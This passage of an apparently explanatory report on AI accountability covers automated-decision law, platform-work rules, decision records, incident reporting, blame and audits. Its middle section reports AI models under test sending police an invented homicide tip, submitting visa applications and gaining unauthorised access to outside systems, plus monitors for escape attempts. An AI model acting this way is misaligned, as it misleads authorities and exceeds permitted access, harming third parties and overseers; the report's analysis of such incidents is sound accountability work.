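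Britain has moved in the other direction with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which removed the general restriction on solely automated decisions and kept it mainly for those based on sensitive information, such as health data. In other cases, an organisation may let software decide if it tells the person, lets them respond and contest the result, and provides human intervention on request. The Act defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement", so organisations can less easily avoid these rules by adding a token reviewer. However, it is now up to the person to challenge a decision after it has taken effect, so the law relies even more on working contact points.

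### The Platform Work Directive

The EU's most detailed rules on contact points apply to people who find work through apps, such as couriers and taxi drivers. About 43 million people in the EU work this way. The Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, is best known for making it easier for them to claim employee status, but its rules on automated decisions also protect the genuinely self-employed.

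If a courier's phone reports two locations at once, the directive allows the platform's software to flag her for suspected account sharing, but only a human may decide to restrict, suspend or close her account. This rule is stricter than Article 22 because neither a contract nor her consent can waive it. If her account is suspended, the platform must give her written reasons no later than the day the suspension takes effect. It must also give her access to a contact person with whom she can discuss the facts and the reasons.

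If she asks for a review, the platform has two weeks to send a precise written reply. A representative, such as a trade union, may be able to request one on her behalf. If the decision violated her rights, the platform must correct it within two weeks or, if that is impossible, compensate her. It must also take steps to avoid such decisions in future, which may include changing the system or no longer using it. Michigan had no such report back to the system owner.

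The people who oversee the platform's automated decisions must have the competence, training and authority to override them. The platform may not dismiss, discipline or otherwise mistreat them for doing this job. It must also work with workers' representatives to evaluate the effects of its automated decisions at least every two years.

The following table compares the directive with the more general EU laws:

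| Step | GDPR | AI Act | Platform Work Directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | For solely automated decisions | For most high-risk uses, from December 2027 | For all automated monitoring and decision systems |
| Channel | Not specified | Not specified | A designated contact person |
| Person with power | Human intervention on request | None for appeals | A human decides on suspensions and reviews them on request |
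| Reasons | Information about the logic involved | Explanation on request | Written, by the day the decision takes effect |
| Deadline | Usually one month | None | Two weeks |
| Correction | A right to contest | None | Rectification or compensation |
| Report back | None | General monitoring only | Steps to prevent similar decisions |

The directive still has two gaps. It requires the contact person to have enough authority to discuss and clarify a decision, but does not require the power to reverse it. A platform could therefore appoint contact people who cannot change decisions, and send requests for review to another department. The directive also protects the staff who oversee and evaluate the system from reprisal, but it is unclear whether this protection covers a contact person who takes a courier's side. National laws could close both gaps by giving the contact and oversight roles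 to the same person.

The two-week limit may also be too long, because the directive does not keep the account open during the review. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) cites a survey of about 1,000 delivery workers in Paris and Bordeaux who earned less than €4 an hour after expenses. More than half had gone a whole day without a proper meal in the past year because they could not afford one. A courier in this position cannot easily wait two weeks for a correct answer.

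Most couriers do not have these rights yet. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so in time, according to a count by the news site EUobserver, reported in Hungarian by Haász (2026) in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*. Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had adopted parts of the directive. The main Czech provisions should take effect on 1 January 2027 (Szabová, 2026, *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive*).

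Germany was much further behind. Eurofound's *Germany advances transposition of the EU Platform Work Directive* (2026) notes that the upper house of parliament asked for a bill in September, when the government had not yet published a draft. Until a country passes a law to implement the directive, a courier there generally cannot enforce it against a private company, because directives bind governments. The Commission can take late countries to the EU's Court of Justice, which fined Germany €34 million in 2025 for its delay over the whistleblower directive.

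### Costs and people who never appeal

The most obvious objection to contact points is that they are expensive. The Stanford essay explains that AI makes the problem worse because another automated decision costs almost nothing, while each disputed one may need individual attention. If all 1,000 of Corven's wrongly suspended claimants rang and each case took a caseworker 45 minutes, the office would need 750 hours, or 20 weeks of one person's time.

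That estimate assumes the office learns nothing from the calls. If the first ten show the problem is seasonal wages, the system owner can search for all similar claims suspended since the update and reinstate them together. The ten calls take seven and a half hours, and the search perhaps another day. If an organisation still gets thousands of valid complaints, its system is making thousands of errors, and removing the contact point would only pass their cost on to the claimants, as Michigan did.

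The objection that few people appeal is harder to answer. KFF, an American health research organisation, studied private Medicare plans, which cover many older Americans. In 2023 their insurers fully or partly refused 3.2 million requests to approve treatment in advance. Patients or their doctors appealed only 11.7% of the refusals, but insurers reversed 81.7% of those they appealed. Not all of these decisions involved AI, and the reversal rate cannot be applied to all refusals, because people are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case. But even if only one in ten of the unchallenged refusals was wrong, about 280,000 errors went uncorrected, almost as many as the roughly 306,000 refusals that insurers reversed on appeal.

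Platform workers seem to have a similar problem, though the evidence is thinner. Simet and Bacciarelli report that nearly a third of the workers in a Human Rights Watch survey in Texas said an algorithm had deactivated their account at least once. Nearly half of these were later cleared of wrongdoing, which suggests that up to one in six respondents had lost access without having done anything wrong. The survey relied on self-reports, and Human Rights Watch campaigns for stronger protection. The survey also doesn't show how many of those who were never cleared gave up.

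People who appeal may often be better off than those who do not. Someone with savings can wait for a decision, and someone who writes official letters at work knows how to phrase a complaint. A contact point could then widen the gap between these groups, because the office would correct the errors that affect confident claimants and might never hear about the rest. Appeals would also give the system owner a distorted picture of where the system fails.

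The best answer to both objections is to re-examine similar cases automatically. When an appeal succeeds because of a fault that could affect others, the owner reopens every case with the same features without waiting for people to complain. The hotel worker's call would then also restore the benefit of a seasonal farm worker who never opened the letter. Michigan eventually reviewed its fraud findings in bulk, but only after years of public criticism and lawsuits. If the agency had done so after the first hundred reversals, it could have stopped much of the harm before taking people's wages and tax refunds.

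The organisation also needs to check some decisions that nobody appealed. Suppose Aldmere reassesses 200 unchallenged suspensions of people who need an interpreter and 200 of people who don't, and finds 18 errors in the first group and six in the second. If the first group rarely complains, complaints would not have revealed this difference. Aldmere can then correct the 24 decisions, look for the cause and ask why so few people who need an interpreter rang.

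Neither measure finds every mistake. If a clerk attaches one claimant's payslips to another's file, no other case has the same fault, and a random sample will probably miss it. The claimant whose file contains the wrong payslips is then likely to be the only person who knows that the decision is wrong.

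## After a failure: records, reporting and who answers

A claimant whose file contains somebody else's payslips can prove the mistake only if the office kept what the clerk looked at. A clerk who handles dozens of suspensions a week will not remember one of them four months later.

### What a record has to hold

A forum needs six pieces of information to reconstruct a single decision. Suppose Aldmere wrongly suspended the hotel worker's benefit on Tuesday 14 July, the day after the faulty update. Its record might look like this:

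| Item | Entry | What a forum can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Her declaration and the tax office's wage data, copied that day | Whether the system had her summer wages |
| Model version | Version 4.2, with its settings and threshold | Whether the update changed the result |
| Output | "Suspend: undeclared income" | What the clerk saw |
| Human action | Clerk confirmed after 40 seconds without opening the declaration | Whether anyone reviewed the case |
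| Reason | "Undeclared income" | What the clerk relied on |
| Approving authority | The clerk, for the suspension; the head of benefits, for version 4.2 | Whom to question |

The office should store a copy of the input rather than a link to the claimant's file. If the woman with the wrong payslips later sends in her own, a link will lead to the corrected file, and nobody will be able to see what the clerk saw. The office must also store the output, because software built on a language model can give a different answer when someone reruns the same case. The clerk should write the reason before anyone complains, because a reason written afterwards is likely to be a defence. In the example, the reason only repeats the output, which suggests the clerk added nothing to the decision.

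*Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (Prégent and Grinbaum, 2026), a training framework for engineers and ethics reviewers, uses audit logs as an example of conflicting ethical requirements, because logs improve accountability but create privacy risks. Aldmere's records would contain the wages and addresses of everyone it had ever suspended. The office can reduce the risk by limiting who may open a record, logging each access, and deleting records once nobody can challenge the decision any longer.

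### From requirement to policy change

The record shows what happened to the hotel worker but not why the system made the mistake. To find that out, Aldmere's head of benefits has to connect the record with documents from before and after the decision:

1. The requirement says that the system must not treat declared wages as concealed.
2. The approval shows that she accepted version 4.2 on Friday 10 July, after tests on 500 old claims. None came from seasonal workers.
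3. The log lists 80 suspensions over two days, nearly all of people with seasonal wages.
4. The incident report states who noticed the problem, when she stopped the system and whom the office told.
5. The policy change adds seasonal workers to the tests for every new version, and names the person who must do this and by when.

If each document refers to the one before it, an auditor can trace the hotel worker's letter back to the gap in the tests, or start from the requirement and check whether anyone ever tested it. Corven installed the update without approving it, so it would have no second document. An auditor would at least learn from the missing document that nobody had decided to use the new version.

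The fifth document is easy to neglect because by then the office has corrected the individual cases and is no longer under pressure. Michigan's officials overturned thousands of false fraud findings without changing the system that produced them.

In *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle*, Ahn (2026) proposes a similar arrangement, in which each ethical requirement has matching evidence, decision rights and remedies. The proposal also includes an audit trail that is hard to alter, and a rule that a system can resume after an automatic stop only when an accountable person authorises it. The audit trail would make it harder to remove a warning quietly, as an official did with the legal objections to Robodebt. Ahn has not built or tested the proposal.

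### Logs and incident reports under the AI Act

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and help providers and deployers monitor the system. The article sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, where the log must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match and who verified it. For a benefits system, the provider decides which events are relevant. An automatic log is also unlikely to contain a clerk's reason, so an office that wants all six items will have to collect some itself.

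Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law sets a different period. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers. Six months can be too short for the people affected. Michigan ruled against Teddy Broe in July 2014, and he wrote to the agency nine months later, after learning what had happened. An agency that deleted its logs after six months would have had none left to check his letter against. Providers must keep a system's technical documentation for ten years, so in such a case a court could study how the system was meant to work but not how it handled one person's case. A deployer can avoid this by keeping the record of any harmful decision until the final appeal deadline has passed.

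Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority of the country where they occurred. An incident is serious if it leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The provider must report as soon as it establishes that the system caused the incident, or that this is reasonably likely, and no later than the following limits:

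| Incident | Time limit after becoming aware |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days |

The provider may send an incomplete report first and finish it later. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the provider, and then the distributor and the authority. The provider must investigate, but until it has informed the authority, it must not change the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The provider can still switch off a harmful system and preserve a copy without altering it, though the rule could tempt it to leave the system running.

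Even after these duties take effect in December 2027, it is unclear whether Corven's thousand wrong letters would count as a serious incident. Nobody died, and the authority would first have to decide whether mistakenly stopping lawful benefits breached an obligation that protects fundamental rights.

The time limits in Article 73 also start when a company becomes aware of an incident, so harm can go unnoticed for any length of time without the company missing a deadline.

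### The false tip to Philadelphia's police

Late on 18 July 2026, Anthropic's AI model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia's police an invented tip about an unsolved killing. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model's assignment was to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One of the pages belonged to PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the public can send the police information. *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (Stan, 2026) reports that the model wrote that it might have information and that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" nearby. The website had given no description of the perpetrator, and the model left no name or contact details.

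The failure began with the model's instructions. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that it had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, "but the instructions did not rule out form submissions". Whoever wrote the instructions had considered harm to accounts and money, but apparently not false statements to the authorities.

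Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, according to an AFP report in The Straits Times, *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). The company shut down the automated testing process responsible and added a validation step for future tests. It told the police on 7 October and met them the next day. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* also gives 7 October, but a note in Anthropic's report gives 8 October.

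Going by the earlier date, the police learned of the tip 81 days after the model sent it. Anthropic took 72 days to notice the tip and nine more to report it, so detection accounted for nearly 90% of the delay. The police could not have shortened the delay themselves, because the message was anonymous, nothing showed that a machine had written it, and they did not know about the incident until Anthropic called. They then found the tip in the site's records, where it had been marked as spam and had never reached the centre that vets tips.

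The police department called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable". It said its own safeguards had limited the effect, but that this did not make it less serious for an AI system to present invented information as coming from someone who knew about a homicide. The department has a good point, because the spam filter belonged to the police and Anthropic cannot take credit for the lack of harm.

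Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* on 9 October 2026. The report describes several kinds of unintended action on real websites, including some run by federal, state and local government agencies in the United States. Anthropic said it had notified each agency and briefed the White House, and that the cases had "minimal real-world impact". It did not name the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. This is a reasonable precaution, but outsiders must rely on Anthropic's judgement of the impact unless an organisation comes forward, as Philadelphia's police did.

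The State Department was also affected. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) report in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* that a model under test had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public form, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them. It learned of them from Anthropic on 8 October, more than four months after the first application.

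Anthropic was slow to detect incidents even though it had stored records of what its models did. In July it searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says that this search missed a set of transcripts, which staff came across in August while preparing material for METR, an outside evaluator. Those transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out the 9.2 million (about 2%) that showed signs of internet access. Claude reviewed these and found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

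The company published that result on 9 September, nearly three weeks before it discovered the police tip. The two findings are consistent, because Anthropic considers the October cases much less severe. But they suggest how a very large search can overlook something that matters to other people, since a reviewer looking for break-ins may have little reason to examine a polite three-sentence message in a web form.

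Outsiders can also notice problems that a company has missed. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published a report on 4 August about its tests of Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that in nine of the institute's 43 test runs, the model took actions outside the test's intended scope that affected real people and organisations. Unlike Philadelphia's police, the institute had the advantage of having run the tests itself and having the transcripts.

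Anthropic's most drastic correction was to turn off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. It said it would keep access off until it had confirmed that its security and monitoring measures would reliably catch such behaviour. This puts the system in a safe state before anyone has fully diagnosed the problem, which Knight Capital's staff failed to do. It also makes the tests less realistic, since models that people use on the web have to be tested without it.

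Other corrections are harder to judge. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, describes an automated monitor that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human. The monitor might not have reacted to the police tip, because that test was supposed to use the web. By October, according to Bot Mutiny, the company had also built tools that blocked all the cases in its report. Blocking known cases is necessary, but a tool designed around them should be expected to do so, and the next incident may look different. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight organisation, welcomed the voluntary disclosure and said it underlined the need for independent verification.

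The same day, the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials, declared that AI companies must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and repair the harm, and that this was "not optional". As Curi and colleagues point out, the statement did not specify how the government would enforce this or what the penalties would be. It also did not define an incident. The AI Act is more precise on these points, but if it had applied, Anthropic would have met its 15-day limit by giving notice nine days after discovery. Neither rule sets a standard for how soon a company should discover an incident. A forum that wants faster detection needs a separate requirement, for example that companies publish the number of days between each incident and its discovery.

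### The moral crumple zone

Nobody was working alongside Claude when it sent the tip, so the police complained to the company. When a person is working with the system, that person often gets the blame instead. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people hold a human operator responsible for the behaviour of an automated system that the operator had limited control over. Elish compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the system and the companies behind it.

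One of her examples is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in 1979. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light on the control panel went out when the valve was signalled to close, and the operators took this to mean that it had closed. Early accounts emphasised the operators' errors, but other people had designed the panel so that the light showed the signal sent to the valve rather than the valve's actual position.

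The best-known test of the idea is a crash on 18 March 2018, when a self-driving car that Uber was testing killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reported in 2019 that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept reclassifying her, and its designers had not allowed for pedestrians outside a crossing. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software was driving.

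The NTSB determined that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road because she was looking at her phone. It also found that Uber had assessed risks inadequately, supervised its operators ineffectively and done too little about automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. It attributed all three failings to an inadequate safety culture. A few months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one. A camera filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings.

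Only Vasquez was held criminally liable. In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for charging the company. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

Elish's description fits this outcome better than it fits the crash. Vasquez had more control than the operators at Three Mile Island, because she could clearly see what the car was doing and had a brake pedal. The NTSB thought an attentive operator would probably have avoided the collision or made it less severe, so Vasquez deserved some of the blame. But Uber chose to put one person alone in a car that rarely needed help, and a person in that position would predictably look away sooner or later. On Thompson's test, Uber's managers could not plead ignorance of this danger, because any competent person in their posts would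 have expected it.

Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks, Arizona suspended the company's tests, and Uber sold its self-driving business in 2020. None of these consequences required a named manager to explain in public why one operator was enough. The NTSB came closest to requiring this because it could examine the whole organisation, but its job is to find causes and recommend improvements, and it cannot punish.

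Decision records can create or prevent a moral crumple zone, depending on what they include. If Aldmere's record gave only the clerk's name and the 40 seconds she spent on the case, any inquiry would end with her. When it also includes the system version, the person who approved that version and the number of cases she had to handle that day, the inquiry leads to the tests that left out seasonal workers and to whoever set her caseload.

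### How consequences reach organisations

Some organisations have tried to blame their software rather than an employee. In November 2022, after his grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. Another page of the site said the airline did not accept claims after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay. It later argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot.

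In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims, understood Air Canada to be arguing that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this a "remarkable submission" and rejected it, holding that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether from a static page or a chatbot. It found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation and ordered it to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

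The decision does not bind other courts, and the sum was small for an airline. Moffatt also had evidence that many people lack, because he had kept a screenshot of the conversation. Without it, he would have had to rely on the company's own records to prove what its chatbot had told him.

California has since put a similar principle into law. Under AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law covers every company in a supply chain, so the retailer, the software vendor and the model developer in the recruitment example would all lose this defence.

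The law still allows other defences. A defendant can argue that its system did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that somebody else was at fault. The argument about foreseeability is close to Matthias's reasoning about learning machines. California prevents companies from relying on the machine's autonomy as such, but a claimant may still lose because nobody could have predicted what the machine did. Each company can also blame the others, and a vendor the claimant has never heard of may hold the evidence she needs.

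Regulators can demand records that a claimant cannot get. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can subpoena a company's documents and require its executives to testify. Its power covers unfair and deceptive practices in general, so it can question an AI company without a new law on AI. A company under investigation has to answer the FTC's questions, which covers two of Bovens's three stages, though an investigation does not mean that the company did anything wrong. The FTC can also question individual executives, even where no law gives them personal duties like those of senior managers in British banks.

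### Punishment and learning

The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, also co-chairs the Super Intelligence Force. He therefore helps lead a body that tells companies to disclose every incident immediately, and runs an agency that could investigate them over what they disclose. A company's lawyers could reasonably advise it to describe its next incident as briefly as possible.

The problem can be put as a rough calculation. A company that thinks only of cost will report an incident if:

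cost of reporting < probability that others find out × cost of having concealed it

Suppose that reporting an incident costs a company $1 million in penalties and lost business. With a 50% chance that outsiders will discover the incident anyway, the company will report it if getting caught concealing it would cost more than $2 million. If the chance is 1%, getting caught would have to cost more than $100 million. The false tip was closer to the second case, because an anonymous message in a spam folder would probably never have led anyone to Anthropic. Real companies also care about their reputation and about doing the right thing, and Anthropic did report the tip, but a forum should not depend on this. It can change the calculation by punishing concealment more heavily, using outside audits to make discovery more likely, or making reporting cheaper.

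Aviation has made reporting less risky for the people who do it. Since 1976, pilots, controllers and other staff in the United States have been able to report mistakes and near misses to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA runs it because people would be reluctant to confess to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can suspend their licences. NASA removes names before sharing the reports. If someone files within ten days of an unintentional violation, the FAA generally imposes no penalty, provided they have had a clean record for the past five years. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

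Danish air traffic controllers used to risk punishment for incidents they reported, and there is some evidence that this fear suppressed reports. A 2001 law made reporting compulsory and confidential and protected people who reported in time. Naviair, the country's air traffic control company, received 980 reports in the first year, compared with about 15 the year before. Some of this increase must come from the new duty to report. Managers can only correct near misses they hear about, but more reports do not prove that flying became safer.

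EU aviation law tries to allow people to learn from mistakes while still punishing serious misconduct, an approach it calls a just culture. It protects employees from punishment for honest mistakes that fit their training and experience, but holds them answerable for gross negligence and deliberate violations. The American scheme would not have protected Vasquez, because somebody died, but it could have protected a colleague who had reported a month earlier that she kept losing concentration when she was alone in the car. Her report might have led the company to bring back the second operator.

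Aviation's immunity for prompt reporting needs adjusting for AI, because most aviation reports come from individuals describing their own errors. If a company received the same immunity for its systems' errors, it could deploy a carelessly built system, report each failure within ten days and face no penalty. The protection therefore suits employees better than companies. An engineer who notices that a test has been sending forms to real websites should be able to report it without risking her job, even if she wrote the faulty instructions. Her employer can receive a lighter penalty for reporting promptly, but it should still repair the harm.

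Confidential reporting also does not tell the people affected what happened. An airline can learn about a dangerous runway approach from NASA's database, but a passenger cannot use it to find out what happened on her own flight. If Anthropic had sent an anonymised report to a similar database, other developers could have added web forms to their instructions, but Philadelphia's detectives would still not have known that one of their tips was false.

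## Tests that tell working accountability from accountability on paper

The benefits offices at Aldmere and Corven have identical policy documents, so an inspector who read only the documents would have to give both offices the same mark. She could tell them apart by asking each head of benefits to switch the system off while she watched. This would take a minute at Aldmere, but the head of benefits at Corven couldn't do it until after the steering committee's next meeting.

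### Why organisations end up with paper accountability

Accountability can exist only on paper without anyone being dishonest. In 1977 the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations often adopt formal structures because outsiders expect them. *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis* (Frimpong, 2026) applies their argument to AI. An organisation under pressure from regulators, investors and customers sets up a structure that makes it look legitimate, but may never connect it to daily work. Sociologists call this separation decoupling.

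A hospital can announce an AI ethics committee within a month. Giving the committee power to refuse purchases would take longer and cause arguments with surgeons and the finance department, so the hospital may settle for one that only gives advice. Its members can work hard and sincerely for years without changing what the hospital buys.

Audits can make this worse. An auditor with two working days for 30 systems has about half an hour for each. In that time she can confirm that a policy names an owner and that somebody signed last year's risk assessment, but she can't find out whether the owner can stop the system. So an organisation that wants to pass with the least effort will concentrate on getting policies and signatures in place. Frimpong cites Michael Power's argument that organisations can become more concerned with being auditable and defensible than with the risk itself.

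Documents are also becoming weaker evidence. The Stanford Law School essay on the accountability lag observes that a credible scientific paper used to take so much effort that its publication was a sign of real work, whereas AI can now imitate the methods, data and citations without the work. The same applies to risk assessments, because a language model can write 40 convincing pages about a system that nobody has tested.

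### The US Justice Department's questions

American prosecutors judge a company's compliance programme when deciding whether to charge the company. The National Law Review's *DOJ Updates Guidance on Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* lists the three questions on which their guidance is based: whether the programme is well designed, whether it has enough resources and power to function, and whether it works in practice. Corven could answer the first question reasonably well from its policy documents. It would fail the second because its owner has no power, and the third because of a thousand wrong letters.

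The Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024) tells prosecutors to consider the new technology a company uses and whether the company has assessed the risks of using it. According to Global Relay's *The DOJ revises Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs to spotlight new tech*, prosecutors should also ask whether the company tests that the technology works as intended and manages AI risks as part of its general risk management.

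On 3 December 2026 the Department of Justice (2026) announced separate guidance for companies that develop, deploy or use AI, which the department now calls "Super Intelligence". Smalley (2026) reports in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* that companies should be able to explain what their AI is authorised to do, how they track its risks, and how managers learn of and respond to incidents. Technical permissions and instructions to "follow the law" do not "by themselves establish effectiveness". By this standard, Anthropic's instructions before the false police tip would have been weak evidence of effectiveness, because they were detailed but still left out web forms.

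Prosecutors should also ask whether a company can reliably reconstruct from its records what people instructed, decided and warned about, and what the system did. Robinson (2026), in *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did*, adds that companies may have to justify "zero data retention", under which a model's provider does not store prompts and outputs. A company might choose this to protect confidential information, but it must then keep its own copy if it wants to explain a decision later.

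A programme can earn credit even if it failed to prevent a crime, and detecting a problem early enough to repair and report it counts strongly in the company's favour. This is sensible because no programme prevents everything, and it makes companies that look for their own faults less reluctant to report them. The guidance creates no new legal duties and does not require any particular kind of record. Prosecutors also ask these questions only when they suspect a crime, so an organisation that makes lawful mistakes may never have to answer them.

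### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since 5 July 2023, bars employers from using certain automated tools for hiring or promotion without a bias audit from the previous year. Employers must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*.

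The audit calculates an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination, though only as a rule of thumb. Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the ratio but doesn't set a minimum.

In autumn 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might, spending up to 30 minutes on each. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that 18 employers had posted audits, 13 had posted notices, and 11 had posted both.

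These figures do not show that the other employers broke the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. Employers judge for themselves whether they meet this test. A company that gives equal weight to a tool's ranking and a recruiter's opinion may be exempt, but it would be covered if it gave the ranking slightly more weight, even if it rejected the same people. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", because outsiders cannot tell whether a missing audit is a violation.

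In a related study, several auditors said that clients with a covered system had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. This can make financial sense, because the fine for one continuing violation is $1,500 a day, or at most $547,500 a year, and a discrimination lawsuit that used the audit as evidence could cost much more. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, yet auditors said that in their experience many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. This suggests that the published audits are more favourable than is typical, though it rests on the auditors' impressions.

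A published audit can also miss discrimination among applicants who do not state their sex or race. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) examined 116 audits and found that many tools' ratios could fall below 0.8 once missing data were taken into account. For example, if 300 men and 300 women state their sex, and 90 of the men and 81 of the women advance, the ratio of the women's advancement rate to the men's is 0.9. If another 200 men and 200 women leave the question blank, and 60 of these men and 30 of these women advance, the ratio for all applicants is 0.74, because 30% of all the men advanced but only 22.2% of all the women.

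The New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, tested the city's enforcement and in December 2025 called it "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's 311 hotline never reached the department responsible. According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, one test caller was told to send the complaint to the employer it was about.

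The department had also reviewed the audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies. All 32 had published audits, so they were making some visible effort to comply. When judging possible violations, the department did not use its workbook for such reviews or consult the city's technology office, though it could have done both.

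The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. But it relied mainly on complaints to find violations, and a shortage of complaints is weak evidence of compliance when most test calls were misrouted. The department accepted ten of the auditors' 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to research why it received so few complaints. It said it lacked the resources to look for violations more actively. Wright and colleagues thought the law gave the department no power to investigate proactively, while the state's auditors thought it did.

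City & State (2026) reported in August that a follow-up audit had found the city still had no complete inventory of its own AI tools, three years after the Comptroller first criticised its "incomplete and ad hoc approaches".

### A test for each part

The test calls were probably the cheapest part of the state's audit, and they revealed a failure that the department's written procedures could not have shown. An organisation can test the rest of an accountability structure in a similar way:

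| Part | Test | Sign of a paper version | Sign of a working version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Take ten recent decisions and find out which software contributed to them | Some of the software is not listed | Every system is listed, with the version in use |
| System owner | Call the named owner and ask what she can change today without permission | She has left, is surprised to be the owner or has to ask a committee | She lists her powers and remembers using one |
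| Responsibility chain | Follow the last serious warning upwards | It stops with a manager, or nobody can find it | Someone with authority answered it in writing by the deadline |
| Intervention point | Hold a timed stop drill | Staff search for a password or someone senior | The person on duty stops the system within the time allowed |
| Fallback | Do the work by hand for half a day | Staff no longer know how | The backlog grows no faster than planned |
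| Reviewers | Plant known errors | Nobody knows how many they catch | The catch rate is known and meets a standard set beforehand |
| Contact point | Make a test complaint through the public channel | The caller gets an apology or another number to ring | The caller reaches someone who can change the decision |
| Records | Reconstruct a random past decision | The file holds only a result and a name | An outsider can establish what happened and who approved it |
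| Supplier | Ask for the evidence behind one output | The supplier refers to its standard terms | The evidence arrives within the agreed time |
| Consequences | Ask what changed after the last confirmed fault | A report promises to learn lessons | A named person changed a test, rule or budget |

A test reveals more if the people being tested do not know when it will happen. Staff should know that the organisation makes test complaints, but not which caller is testing them. The stop drill should sometimes take place while the owner is on holiday, since faults can occur then too. The person timing it should record the detection, decision and action times separately. Before any claimant received a wrong letter, a drill at Corven would have revealed the five-week wait.

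Someone outside the team should choose the decision to reconstruct, because the team would naturally offer its best-documented case. One successful reconstruction is also weak evidence. Even if an auditor picks 20 decisions at random and can reconstruct them all, up to about 14% of all decisions could still be impossible to reconstruct, at 95% confidence. If 14% were impossible to reconstruct, the chance of 20 successes in a row would be 0.86²⁰, or about 5%.

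Passing every test would not prove that the structure protects people. Gaube and colleagues judge human oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, and they distinguish three increasingly demanding ways to do this. People may take over when a system fails, detect its errors, or work with it so well that together they do better than either would alone. The fallback drill tests the first and planted errors test the second. Testing the third requires a comparison like those made in randomised trials, which most benefits offices could not carry out.

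### What 14 out of 100 means

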